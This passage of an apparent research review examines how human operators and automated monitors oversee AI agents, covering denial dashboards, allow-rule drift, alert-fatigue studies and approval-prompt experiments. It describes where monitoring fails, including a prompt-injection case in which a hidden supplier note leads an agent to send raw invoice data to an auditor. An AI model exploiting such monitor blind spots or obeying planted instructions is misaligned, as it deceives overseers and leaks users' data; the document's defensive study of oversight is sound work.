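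A view of first-seen actions would instead show only what the agents had never done before. Axelsson describes the equivalent in computer security, which treats anything unusual as suspect. It can reveal misuse of legitimate permissions, which is very hard to capture in a rule. However, it takes a lot of computing, and an attacker may gradually get the system to treat bad behaviour as normal. With agents, this could happen without any attacker. The invoice agent's upload went to a website that other agents had presumably used for months, so a filter that checked only destinations would not treat it as new. A filter that also checked the kind of data might, but it would probably flag many more harmless actions.

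The whole-session view takes a long time to read if denials are spread across many sessions. If a third of sessions contain one, as in *Permission Denied*, the operator has to read about 6,600 lines. Reading only the ten sessions with the most denials takes 50 minutes, and grouping duplicates could save most of that time. But many of those ten sessions may belong to agents that kept retrying a blocked download, and a session with a single denial can be the dangerous one. In the invoice example, the only denial was a false alarm unrelated to the harmful upload that followed 21 seconds later, so an operator who opened that session would have found the upload by luck.

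Linking related steps requires software that follows data from one action to the next. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to create each new file. If a report draws on raw invoices, the monitor treats the report as descended from them, even though the agent may have copied nothing sensitive. When the agent proposes to send the report, the monitor can compare the report's origins with what the user allowed. It gives a separate verdict when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence does not pass as safe. In a benchmark test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

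Harm can also build up through repetition. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps running totals, such as the number of calls to a tool or the sum of an amount across calls. It counts only calls that went ahead, because a blocked call adds nothing. Suppose an agent issues 40 refunds of $50, each within the rules. No single refund would look wrong, and a denial filter would show none of them, but a limit on the total could trigger after the twentieth.

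Such software costs money and can slow agents down. The automated check in *LatentRiskBench* costs an estimated $0.0028 per action, or $56 for the invented shift. Its median delay is 0.43 seconds, but the slowest 5% of checks take 1.9 seconds or more. A company could reduce both the expense and the delay by checking every action with outside effects before it runs and only a sample of the rest. The operator would still have to review the check's findings, some of which could be false alarms.

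### Sampling the allowed actions

A random sample is the only view in the table that requires no theory about what harm looks like, but it is very bad at finding rare events. If the operator samples 200 of the 19,782 allowed actions, each of the two harmful actions has about a 1% chance of being included. The chance of including at least one is therefore about 2%, and the operator would still have to recognise it. Raising that chance to 50% would take a sample of about 5,800 actions.

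Random checks work much better when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people at AI companies understand the research that AI does for them. If a quarter of these checks would end in failure, 17 checks are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The operator in the invented shift would have to sample about 17,800 of the allowed actions for the same chance, so sampling would save little work compared with checking them all.

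Even when a sample contains no harmful actions, there could also be many outside it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measures how often agents do damage when they repeat a task. For a task with no damage in eight runs, the 95% confidence interval still reaches up to 37%. The same method applied to 200 sampled actions, all harmless, gives an upper limit of about 1.8%. At that limit, about 360 of the actions the policy engine allowed could be harmful, when the true number is two.

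Sampling is useful because it can reveal a large change. Suppose a badly written allow rule lets 200 harmful actions through in a single shift. The denials would show no sign of this, but a sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 87% of the time. For a similar reason, *Comprehension Audits* recommends that at least some checks be random, so a company can follow trends. Actions chosen because they look suspicious can't be used to estimate how much harm there is overall.

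### Why a falling denial count is ambiguous

Companies that track denials will be pleased when the number goes down. Keven Knight, who runs the security company Talion, writes that people often present a reduction in alerts as a success, when it may only mean that somebody or something else is now deciding what matters. He offers no data, but the invented shift shows how this could happen.

Suppose a later shift has 109 denials, half as many as before, and nine of them are for harmful actions. One explanation is that the agents have improved. They now attempt ten harmful actions instead of 20, the policy engine still catches 90% of these, and they also break rules in harmless ways half as often. The other explanation is that the agents behave just as before, but somebody has written an allow rule for a busy website. Transfers to that website used to account for half of the denials, 100 harmless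 and nine harmful, and all of them now go ahead.

| | Original shift | Agents improve | New allow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 218 | 109 | 109 |
| Harmful denials | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Harmful actions that took effect | 2 | 1 | 11 |

An operator who filters to denials would see the same list in both cases. Even if they reviewed every line and judged each one correctly, they would not learn whether one harmful action had taken effect or 11.

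Both explanations are plausible. Agents can improve when they get better information about the rules. Sankar and colleagues found that blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 when the policy engine told agents which rule they had broken and how to comply. But companies also write allow rules in response to denials, and some products encourage this. NVIDIA advises OpenShell users to start with a minimal policy and expand it based on denied connections.

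OpenShell's optional policy advisor makes this easier because it can turn a group of denials into a draft allow rule for a developer to approve. If samples of the blocked requests are available, the draft can specify the request type and path. Otherwise it covers the whole destination. In NVIDIA's terminal display, one key approves every pending rule at once, after a confirmation. With a precision of 8%, most pending rules would concern harmless requests and an operator might well lose patience with them, but approving everything would also allow the harmful requests.

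The same problem occurs in SELinux, an older security system that restricts what programs on a Linux computer may do. SELinux comes with a tool that writes allow rules from logged denials. According to Red Hat's *Allowing Access*, these rules may allow more access than the program needs. Other SELinux rules keep a denial out of the log while the action stays blocked. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that programs often probe for more access than they require, and these rules stop harmless probing from filling the log. Adding one can therefore lower the count of logged denials even though neither the program's behaviour nor its permissions have changed.

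A company can separate these explanations if it has kept the right records. The simplest check is to list the actions that a new rule has allowed. In the example, a reviewer would need 55 minutes to go through all 109 and would find the nine harmful transfers. A more thorough check is to run the later shift's actions through the old rules. If the old rules would have denied about 218 of them, the agents have not improved. Sankar and colleagues reproduced all 7,720 of the policy engine's decisions by replaying the records of their guarded runs, so this check is feasible when the log includes the facts behind each decision. The result is inexact because an agent would have acted differently after a denial.

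Both checks require a record of allowed actions, which a company that cares mainly about denials may not keep. For firewalls, Tenable's *Ensure logging is enabled on all firewall policies* recommends logging both allowed and denied traffic so that analysts can investigate incidents later. It also notes that logging is off by default in new policies.

Even a complete log does not show what share of harmful actions the policy engine catches, because nobody has labeled the harmful actions it missed. A company could estimate that share by planting harmful requests in a test environment and counting how many go through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a similar test for the people who approve actions. The company's estimate would apply only to the kinds of harm it thought to plant, and it has probably already written rules for those.

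## What hospitals, control rooms and security teams have measured about alert fatigue

The arithmetic of denial filters depends on an operator reading every line on the list and judging it correctly. Operators do neither reliably, and researchers in other fields have spent decades measuring how often people fail at such tasks. Their results show fairly consistently that people miss rare things and stop responding to alerts that seldom matter. The evidence that people get worse simply because time passes is more mixed.

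### Searching for something rare

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it moved two steps instead of one. They missed about one in six of these double steps during the first half hour and about one in four after that. The task required almost no judgement, so declining attention is the most likely explanation.

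Finding a harmful action in a decision stream resembles searching a picture for an object. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. With rare tools, they were also much quicker to decide that a display contained none, which suggests that people stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything.

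Some of these misses may happen because people answer too fast. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who could correct their previous answer caught many of their own mistakes, because they noticed the target just after answering. This supports adding a short delay between an operator's approval and the action, so that the operator can withdraw the approval. The delay would not help an operator who never noticed anything wrong.

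The problem gets worse as targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of people playing Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the study's abstract, detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in frequency brought a similar gain. The data cover millions of searches, though the players had nothing at stake.

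Professionals also miss rare targets when the stakes are high. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists missed fewer when they read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer. The two settings presumably differed in other ways, such as how rushed the readers were, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

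These results suggest that the denial filter also makes harmful actions easier to recognise, an advantage the arithmetic doesn't include. In the invented shift, 20 of the 20,000 actions (0.1%) were harmful, which is within the range where the game's players found about a quarter of the targets. Filtering to denials raises the proportion to 8%, so the operator will probably recognise more of the harmful actions that remain on the list. Among the allowed actions, the proportion is only 0.01%, so operators told to read those as well probably won't find much, even if they're given the time.

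The 8% may also be too optimistic. Stephen Mitroff, a researcher on the game study, says players responded to how often each particular item appeared. An operator who sees blocked deletions all day may be good at judging deletions and still overlook the year's only attempt to copy a password file.

### Drug alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospital software warns clinicians when they prescribe a drug that interacts badly with another or that the patient is allergic to. The clinician can change the prescription or override the alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

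People usually attribute these rates to alert fatigue, but Ancker and colleagues point out that the term covers two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians receive so many uninformative alerts that they cannot pick out the ones that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians get used to familiar alerts. A hospital would respond to overload by removing uninformative alerts, and to desensitisation by changing how the alerts look.

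To compare the explanations, the researchers examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The records held about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. The acceptance rate for drug alerts was below 1%, which left it little room to fall, so the clearest results concern the reminders.

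Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit than their colleagues were about 30% less likely to accept any given reminder (14% instead of 20%, for example). Acceptance was also about 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference.

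Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation. Of six new reminders that they could follow for at least six months, only one showed an early peak and then a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and the decline was probably because patients who came in later had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and the paper cites another study in which responses to a new kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation may also be stronger over shorter periods, since detection fell within a session in an experiment with agent prompts.

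After clinicians in the study had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. This suggests that a dashboard should avoid showing repeats of the same event. An operator who has judged a denial harmless will probably treat similar denials the same way, so listing them separately takes up attention with almost no benefit.

The study's main limitation is that nobody judged whether the overrides were correct. Clinicians often know things the software does not, such as that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. Accepting 1% of alerts would be right if only 1% of them mattered. The study also compared clinicians who differ in other ways. Nurse practitioners, for example, were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, and the researchers could only suggest reasons, such as nurse practitioners having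 less training in pharmacology.

Research on wearable patient monitors has also found mostly negative effects from alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and four mixed effects. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

Asking staff whether they feel fatigued can be misleading. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said that the system's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, and so felt no fatigue. Operators who have stopped looking at an agent dashboard could also report no fatigue in a company survey.

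### Security teams and the alerts they sort

The existing job most like watching agents is probably that of a security analyst. In a security operations centre, software raises alerts about activity on an organisation's computers, and analysts decide which alerts need action. The alerts are varied, most are harmless, and the meaning of each depends on what the organisation normally does.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The researchers recruited through senior managers, so the sample isn't random, and they collected analysts' opinions rather than measuring their performance.

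In the interviews, analysts distinguished alerts in which the software misread what happened from "benign triggers", in which the rule works as written but the activity is legitimate. Benign triggers were much more common. One centre had a customer that apparently sold folding tables, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. The rule was poor, but the team could not switch it off.

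The blocked deletion in the invoice example is also a benign trigger. More accurate detection would not have prevented it, because the agent did request the kind of command that the rule forbids. The rule did not account for the folder being worthless. Analysts often lack this kind of context too. One team investigated a lot of unfamiliar traffic and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

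Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115.6 million network alerts recorded between 2018 and 2022 at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to successful attacks and at least 27% to failed ones, while 49% were benign triggers. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine. At 30 seconds an alert, reviewing even 24,000 would take each team member 22 hours a day, so software has to do most of the sorting.

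The 0.01% makes the task look slightly harder than it is, because one attack can set off many alerts. In a break-in in November 2021, the monitoring software raised about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of them about what the attacker did after taking over the server. An analyst needed to notice only one of these alerts to start investigating, but it would have been too late to prevent the takeover.

Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts at all, which is a more worrying result for anyone who relies on a filtered list. The analysts would have missed these attacks even if they had judged every alert perfectly. The data come from one centre with an unusually open research network, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that the proportions hold elsewhere. Still, the four attacks are a real example of the problem in the invented shift, where the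 operator's list contained none of the harm that took effect.

Security teams can also notice an alert and fail to act on it. When attackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, its software detected the malware, and a security team in Bangalore saw the alarm and passed it to a team in Minneapolis. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the Minneapolis team took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that many teams avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust the tools.

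Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly separated real problems from false alarms in 83% of cases, but they could rarely give a correct justification. With so few participants, the 83% is only a rough guide. If a company asked operators to write down a reason for each approval, a poor reason would not show that the decision was wrong, and collecting reasons would add work to every prompt.

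Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks or groups alerts. Only a small number had tested the software in a working security centre, while most used public test data or simulations. The review also offers a definition of alert fatigue that an organisation could measure. It uses three quantities:

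| Quantity | What it measures | What a company needs to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious | The correct answer for each alert |
| Uninvestigated rate | Share of all alerts on which nobody makes a decision | The log |
| Decline in decision quality | Accuracy at the start of a shift minus accuracy later on | The correct answers, and the time of each decision |

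Alert fatigue is present when any of these exceeds a limit that the organisation sets. Most dashboards could easily report the uninvestigated rate, but it is of limited use because it counts denials as investigated even when an operator clears 200 of them in a minute. The decline in quality is closest to what people usually mean by fatigue, and for this Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports. To measure this decline, an organisation must know the correct answers in advance.

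### Browser warnings, which people heed more often

Web browsers show a full-page warning when a site looks dangerous. Early laboratory studies suggested that hardly anyone pays attention to these warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this against real behaviour by recording how users responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome during May and June 2013.

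People clicked through 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake websites used to steal passwords). Firefox users clicked through 33% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, which proves the site's identity, and Chrome users clicked through 70.2%.

The gap between the two kinds of warning probably exists because nearly every malware or phishing warning was correct, while many certificate warnings came from harmless mistakes in website setup. This fits the hospital results, where people also responded to warnings that usually indicated a real problem. For dashboards, it suggests that operators will take denials seriously if the company eliminates most of the false ones.

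The gap between the browsers suggests that design matters. Chrome users could dismiss the certificate warning with one click, while Firefox users needed three. Firefox also remembered the exception by default, whereas Chrome repeated its warning on every visit. Some of the gap may therefore come from how click-throughs were counted, since someone who visited the same badly configured site ten times would add ten to Chrome's total but only one to Firefox's. People also chose their own browsers, so the study cannot isolate the effect of any single feature.

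Firefox's remembered exception is much like an allow rule. About a fifth of the Firefox users who clicked through a certificate warning unticked the box that made the exception permanent. Akhawe and Felt take this as evidence that people were thinking about the choice. The rest kept the default, so a coding agent that offers "don't ask again" should probably not preselect it.

Akhawe and Felt found signs that technically skilled users ignored warnings more often, which bears on who should watch agents. However, they inferred skill from the use of test versions of the browsers. They also warn against relying on laboratory results, which bears on how to study the people who do the watching. In one earlier experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

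### How industrial plants limit alarms

Control rooms in refineries and power stations have gone further than most workplaces in setting rules for alarms. One reason is the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

Much of the industry now draws on EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of companies that run such plants, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an alarm as something that requires a timely response from the operator. For each of a plant's alarms, engineers write down the cause, the consequence of ignoring it and what the operator should do. If there is nothing to do, the event should be logged without sounding an alarm.

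Most denials would fail this test. The policy engine has already blocked the action, and if the agent has moved on, the operator has nothing urgent to do. A denial would qualify as an alarm if it were a sign that somebody should stop the agent, for example because an attacker may be controlling it. Whoever maintains the rules could review the other denials later. Sorting a dashboard by this test is better than sorting it by the outcome column, and it could also turn some allowed actions, such as an upload to an unfamiliar website, into alarms.

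The documents also set target alarm rates for a single operator. About one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable, about two is the most an operator can manage for long, and more than ten is a "flood". If the invented shift lasted eight hours, its 218 denials would average 4.5 every ten minutes, more than twice the manageable rate. Grouping duplicates would bring the rate down to about 2.9. Cutting the policy engine's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would bring it down to 0.8.

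These targets come largely from experience and surveys of control rooms, so they are not precise limits on human attention. They also assume that an alarm requires real work from the operator, such as finding a faulty valve and adjusting the plant around it. An operator who can dismiss a denial in 30 seconds should be able to handle more than two in ten minutes, but one who has to read the whole session each time may not manage even two.

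Plant operators can also "shelve" an alarm that keeps sounding for a known reason, which hides it for a fixed time before it returns automatically. Software can also silence alarms that make no sense in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that somebody has switched off. A dashboard could similarly shelve denials from an agent that keeps retrying a blocked download.

Shelving a denial is safer than writing an allow rule, although both reduce the number of alerts on screen. When a denial is shelved, the policy engine keeps blocking the action, and the operator just doesn't see the alert for an hour. An allow rule lets the action run, often permanently. The rule that let the invoice agent upload customers' addresses was months old, and an expiry date might have prevented the upload.

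Hospital data offer some evidence that removing useless alerts helps, but suggest that it doesn't solve the problem. In a before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, and the share of alerts that its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%.

### Testing operators with planted threats

Airports check whether screeners are still paying attention with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software notifies screeners that the threat was artificial if they report it, and also notifies them if they miss it. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the airport can record how often each screener catches planted threats during ordinary work.

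The method may improve detection as well as measure it. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, and the planted ones make threats less rare. Given what Wolfe and colleagues found about rarity, there is good reason to expect this to make screeners search more carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in an agent's output for the same purpose. They suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining for the operator. They also list signs that don't require planted errors, such as an operator spending less and less time per review while approving just as much, or disagreeing with the agent less often. These signs are easier to collect but much more ambiguous than a missed canary, because operators also speed up as they learn the job and may disagree less because the agent has improved.

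A canary on a dashboard could be a fake entry showing an upload of customer records. The company should put some canaries among the allowed actions. An operator who filters to denials would miss all of them, and the company would learn that the operator isn't checking allowed actions, which canaries in the denial list could not reveal.

Writing a convincing canary is harder than pasting a gun into a picture of a suitcase. Many actions are harmful only because of earlier steps, so the software would have to invent a plausible session around the canary, or an operator who opened the trace would spot the fake at once. Operators might also learn to recognise canaries while missing real harmful actions.

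A company needs a fair number of canaries to estimate reliably how often an operator catches them. If an operator catches 18 of 20, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. At one canary a day, 20 tests of one person would take a month of working days. Pooling results across a team is quicker. It also reduces a problem raised by Mitchell and colleagues, that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for performance reviews.

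### Whether these findings apply to agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the older problems worse. People who hand work to an agent practise it less, so they gradually lose the skill they need to judge the result. They also lose track of what is happening, because they read about the work instead of doing it. They are then tempted to rely on the agent's summary instead of checking the work. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

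The paper, whose slogan is "oversight degrades the overseer", also argues that if a company uses operators' approvals to train its agents, tired operators will reward whatever is easiest to approve. The agents may then learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that make careful review even less likely.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that reports no new experiment. Some of the evidence concerns people who used AI to write essays or code, not tomonitor an agent, and the training loop is a warning about what could happen. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while following a plan with many steps. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people couldn't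 get better at it.

Mitchell and colleagues expect better displays to solve only part of the problem. They recommend showing related actions together so that an operator can judge them as a unit. But they doubt that people will read detailed explanations, and they say that no display can cure the tiredness of a long session. They therefore also want breaks, rotation between tasks and a rule that nobody oversees an agent whose output they benefit from. The hospital study does not settle whether breaks would help, because it measured workload over a year rather than hours into a shift.

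The older results also apply unevenly, because reading agents' actions differs from watching a clock or an X-ray screen. A double step of Mackworth's pointer always looked the same, and anyone who saw it recognised it. But an operator can look directly at an upload of customer data and let it pass, because it can look exactly like a harmless upload. Studies of attention alone will therefore tend to underestimate how much operators miss. The security studies are a better guide, because security analysts, like agent operators, have to know what is normal for the organisation.

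Operators may also be in a weaker position than clinicians. A doctor who overrides a drug alert has examined the patient and chosen the drug, while an operator who approves an agent's action may know little about the task beyond what the agent has reported. High override rates in hospitals partly reflect good judgement, but a company can't assume that its operators are using good judgement when they approve nearly everything.

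The most hopeful difference is that an agent can wait. A refinery keeps running while its operators work out what is wrong, but an approval prompt holds the action until somebody answers. The operator has time to open the trace or ask a colleague, and cannot miss the request by looking away. Drug alerts and browser warnings also make people stop, but Chrome users still clicked through 70% of certificate warnings, and the New York clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. People seem to use the pause to think mainly when earlier interruptions have been worthwhile.

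## Experiments in which people approve or refuse agent actions

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether people refuse harmful actions at approval prompts. In the largest experiment, people rarely refused them. Smaller experiments suggest that people do better when they expect danger and can see what the agent did earlier.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment, not on their own projects, and answered approval prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

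The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The 95% confidence interval for the testers' refusal rate is about 12% to 16%, so chance could explain only a small part of this gap.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's refusal rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The drop in the testers' refusals looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the testers who had answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, they might have approved the command even early in a session.

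People who review agent-written code show a similar decline over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers and found that approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% as reviewers gained experience, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The data are records of ordinary work, so some of the increase in approvals could have come from agents writing better code.

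### What a person adds to an automatic reviewer

Anthropic reports that the automatic reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
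| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company has a person check every command that the automatic reviewer allows. If this person behaves like the testers, they will refuse six of the 116 dangerous commands that reach them. This raises detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, but the person also has to answer a prompt for every harmless command the reviewer allows.

If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands. They refused only six, which suggests that the commands that get past the model are also harder for people to recognise, and that a person would be a less useful backup. Six is a small number, though, and many testers may have seen the same command. The article doesn't give the number of different commands.

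The result would be much worse if the company let the person overrule the reviewer. People who behaved like the testers would approve 800 of the 937 commands the reviewer had stopped, so only 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%) would stay blocked. A warning that the reviewer had objected would presumably make people more careful, but the testers got no such warning, so the study didn't measure its effect.

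### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells the product it tested, and it decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous. Its article doesn't link to a full paper, and no outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

The testers worked in a disposable environment, so someone who approved a command that deletes everything may have correctly judged that the files didn't matter. Akhawe and Felt's warning about relying on laboratory results applies here. A developer connected to a company's live database would probably refuse more often. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

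It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. They are described as "professional testers" in the article's text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes. Someone who tests software for a living may not recognise a command that copies passwords to another computer. The 13.6% may therefore include both people who did not read the prompt and people who read it but did not understand it.

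The most important missing number is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that each reviewer stops. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. A company also needs the false-alarm rate to choose between a person and the automatic reviewer.

These weaknesses probably don't reverse the result. Even if real stakes tripled the testers' refusal rate to 41%, it would be less than half of the reviewer's. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he notes that the automatic reviewer let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation, mainly of the article's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in web pages and files.

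### People who know they are looking for danger

A browser game gives some idea of how well people recognise dangerous commands when they are looking for them. Players spend a minute approving or denying a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports more than 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

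Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the commands were different and the players were volunteers. Still, the players did much better despite the time pressure, which suggests that many of the testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

Players approved 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes a whole disk, but 35.0% of commands that read stored passwords or exceeded the task in similar ways. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, more than any other threat. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, the script sent data to an outside address, and the agent's history just above the prompt showed this. Players approved three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran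 hostile code.

The game also recorded false alarms, which Anthropic's article doesn't report. Players blocked one harmless command, which deletes old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five harmless commands. Some of the others caught every threat by blocking everything. Seven percent of all players approved everything.

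scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* does not claim that its game is an academic study. Nobody assigned players to conditions, and the same person could have played many times. Misses rose towards the end of a session. The article describes this as fatigue within 60 seconds, which seems too confident because players who saw the clock running out may have rushed.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

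A person can read an approval prompt carefully, understand it and still approve a harmful action, because the harm may depend on what the agent did earlier. Hossain and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from one supplier contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor.

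The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. The request itself looks normal, since the agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. A policy engine that checks one action at a time would allow it, and so would most people who saw only the prompt.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of them one of four displays. The plainest described the agent's action in a few words. Another added the exact details of the request, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's steps.

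The last display contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence. It showed the user's instruction, quoted, at the top and, above the buttons, a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It also highlighted the log entries that supported this statement. The volunteers still had to work out for themselves that the action broke the instruction.

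Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire in which higher scores mean more effort.

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
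| Details, user's instruction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when the display gave them more information. They also refused slightly more harmless requests, but the share of correct decisions rose from 68.3% with the plainest display to 80.8% with the last one, so they weren't just refusing more of everything. The added information took more time and effort to review. Most approval prompts in the survey by Wang and colleagues show a raw command. The closest match in the experiment is the display with exact details, with which people approved 43.3% of harmful requests.

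It is much less certain that arranging the facts helped. The log and the summary differ only in arrangement, and the volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the summary. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so this may have made no difference to harmful approvals. There is slightly better evidence that the arrangement saved time, about five seconds per decision.

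People still made many mistakes with the best display, the one-sentence summary. They approved seven of 40 requests that were plainly forbidden, such as those naming a prohibited recipient. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they approved seven of 30, the same as with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Only 20 people used each display, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The volunteers also saw only correct summaries, though summaries in real use would sometimes be wrong. The researchers say that a confident wrong summary could cause automation bias, which the summaries were meant to reduce. They recommend a follow-up study with deliberately wrong summaries.

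### Letting the monitor block the action

The facts in the summary come from the researchers' file-tracking monitor. Hossain and colleagues also tested having this monitor block actions without asking anyone. They ran two small language models as agents, each on 120 tasks that contained an attack. Blocking reduced the number of runs with forbidden actions from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120, with totals falling from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

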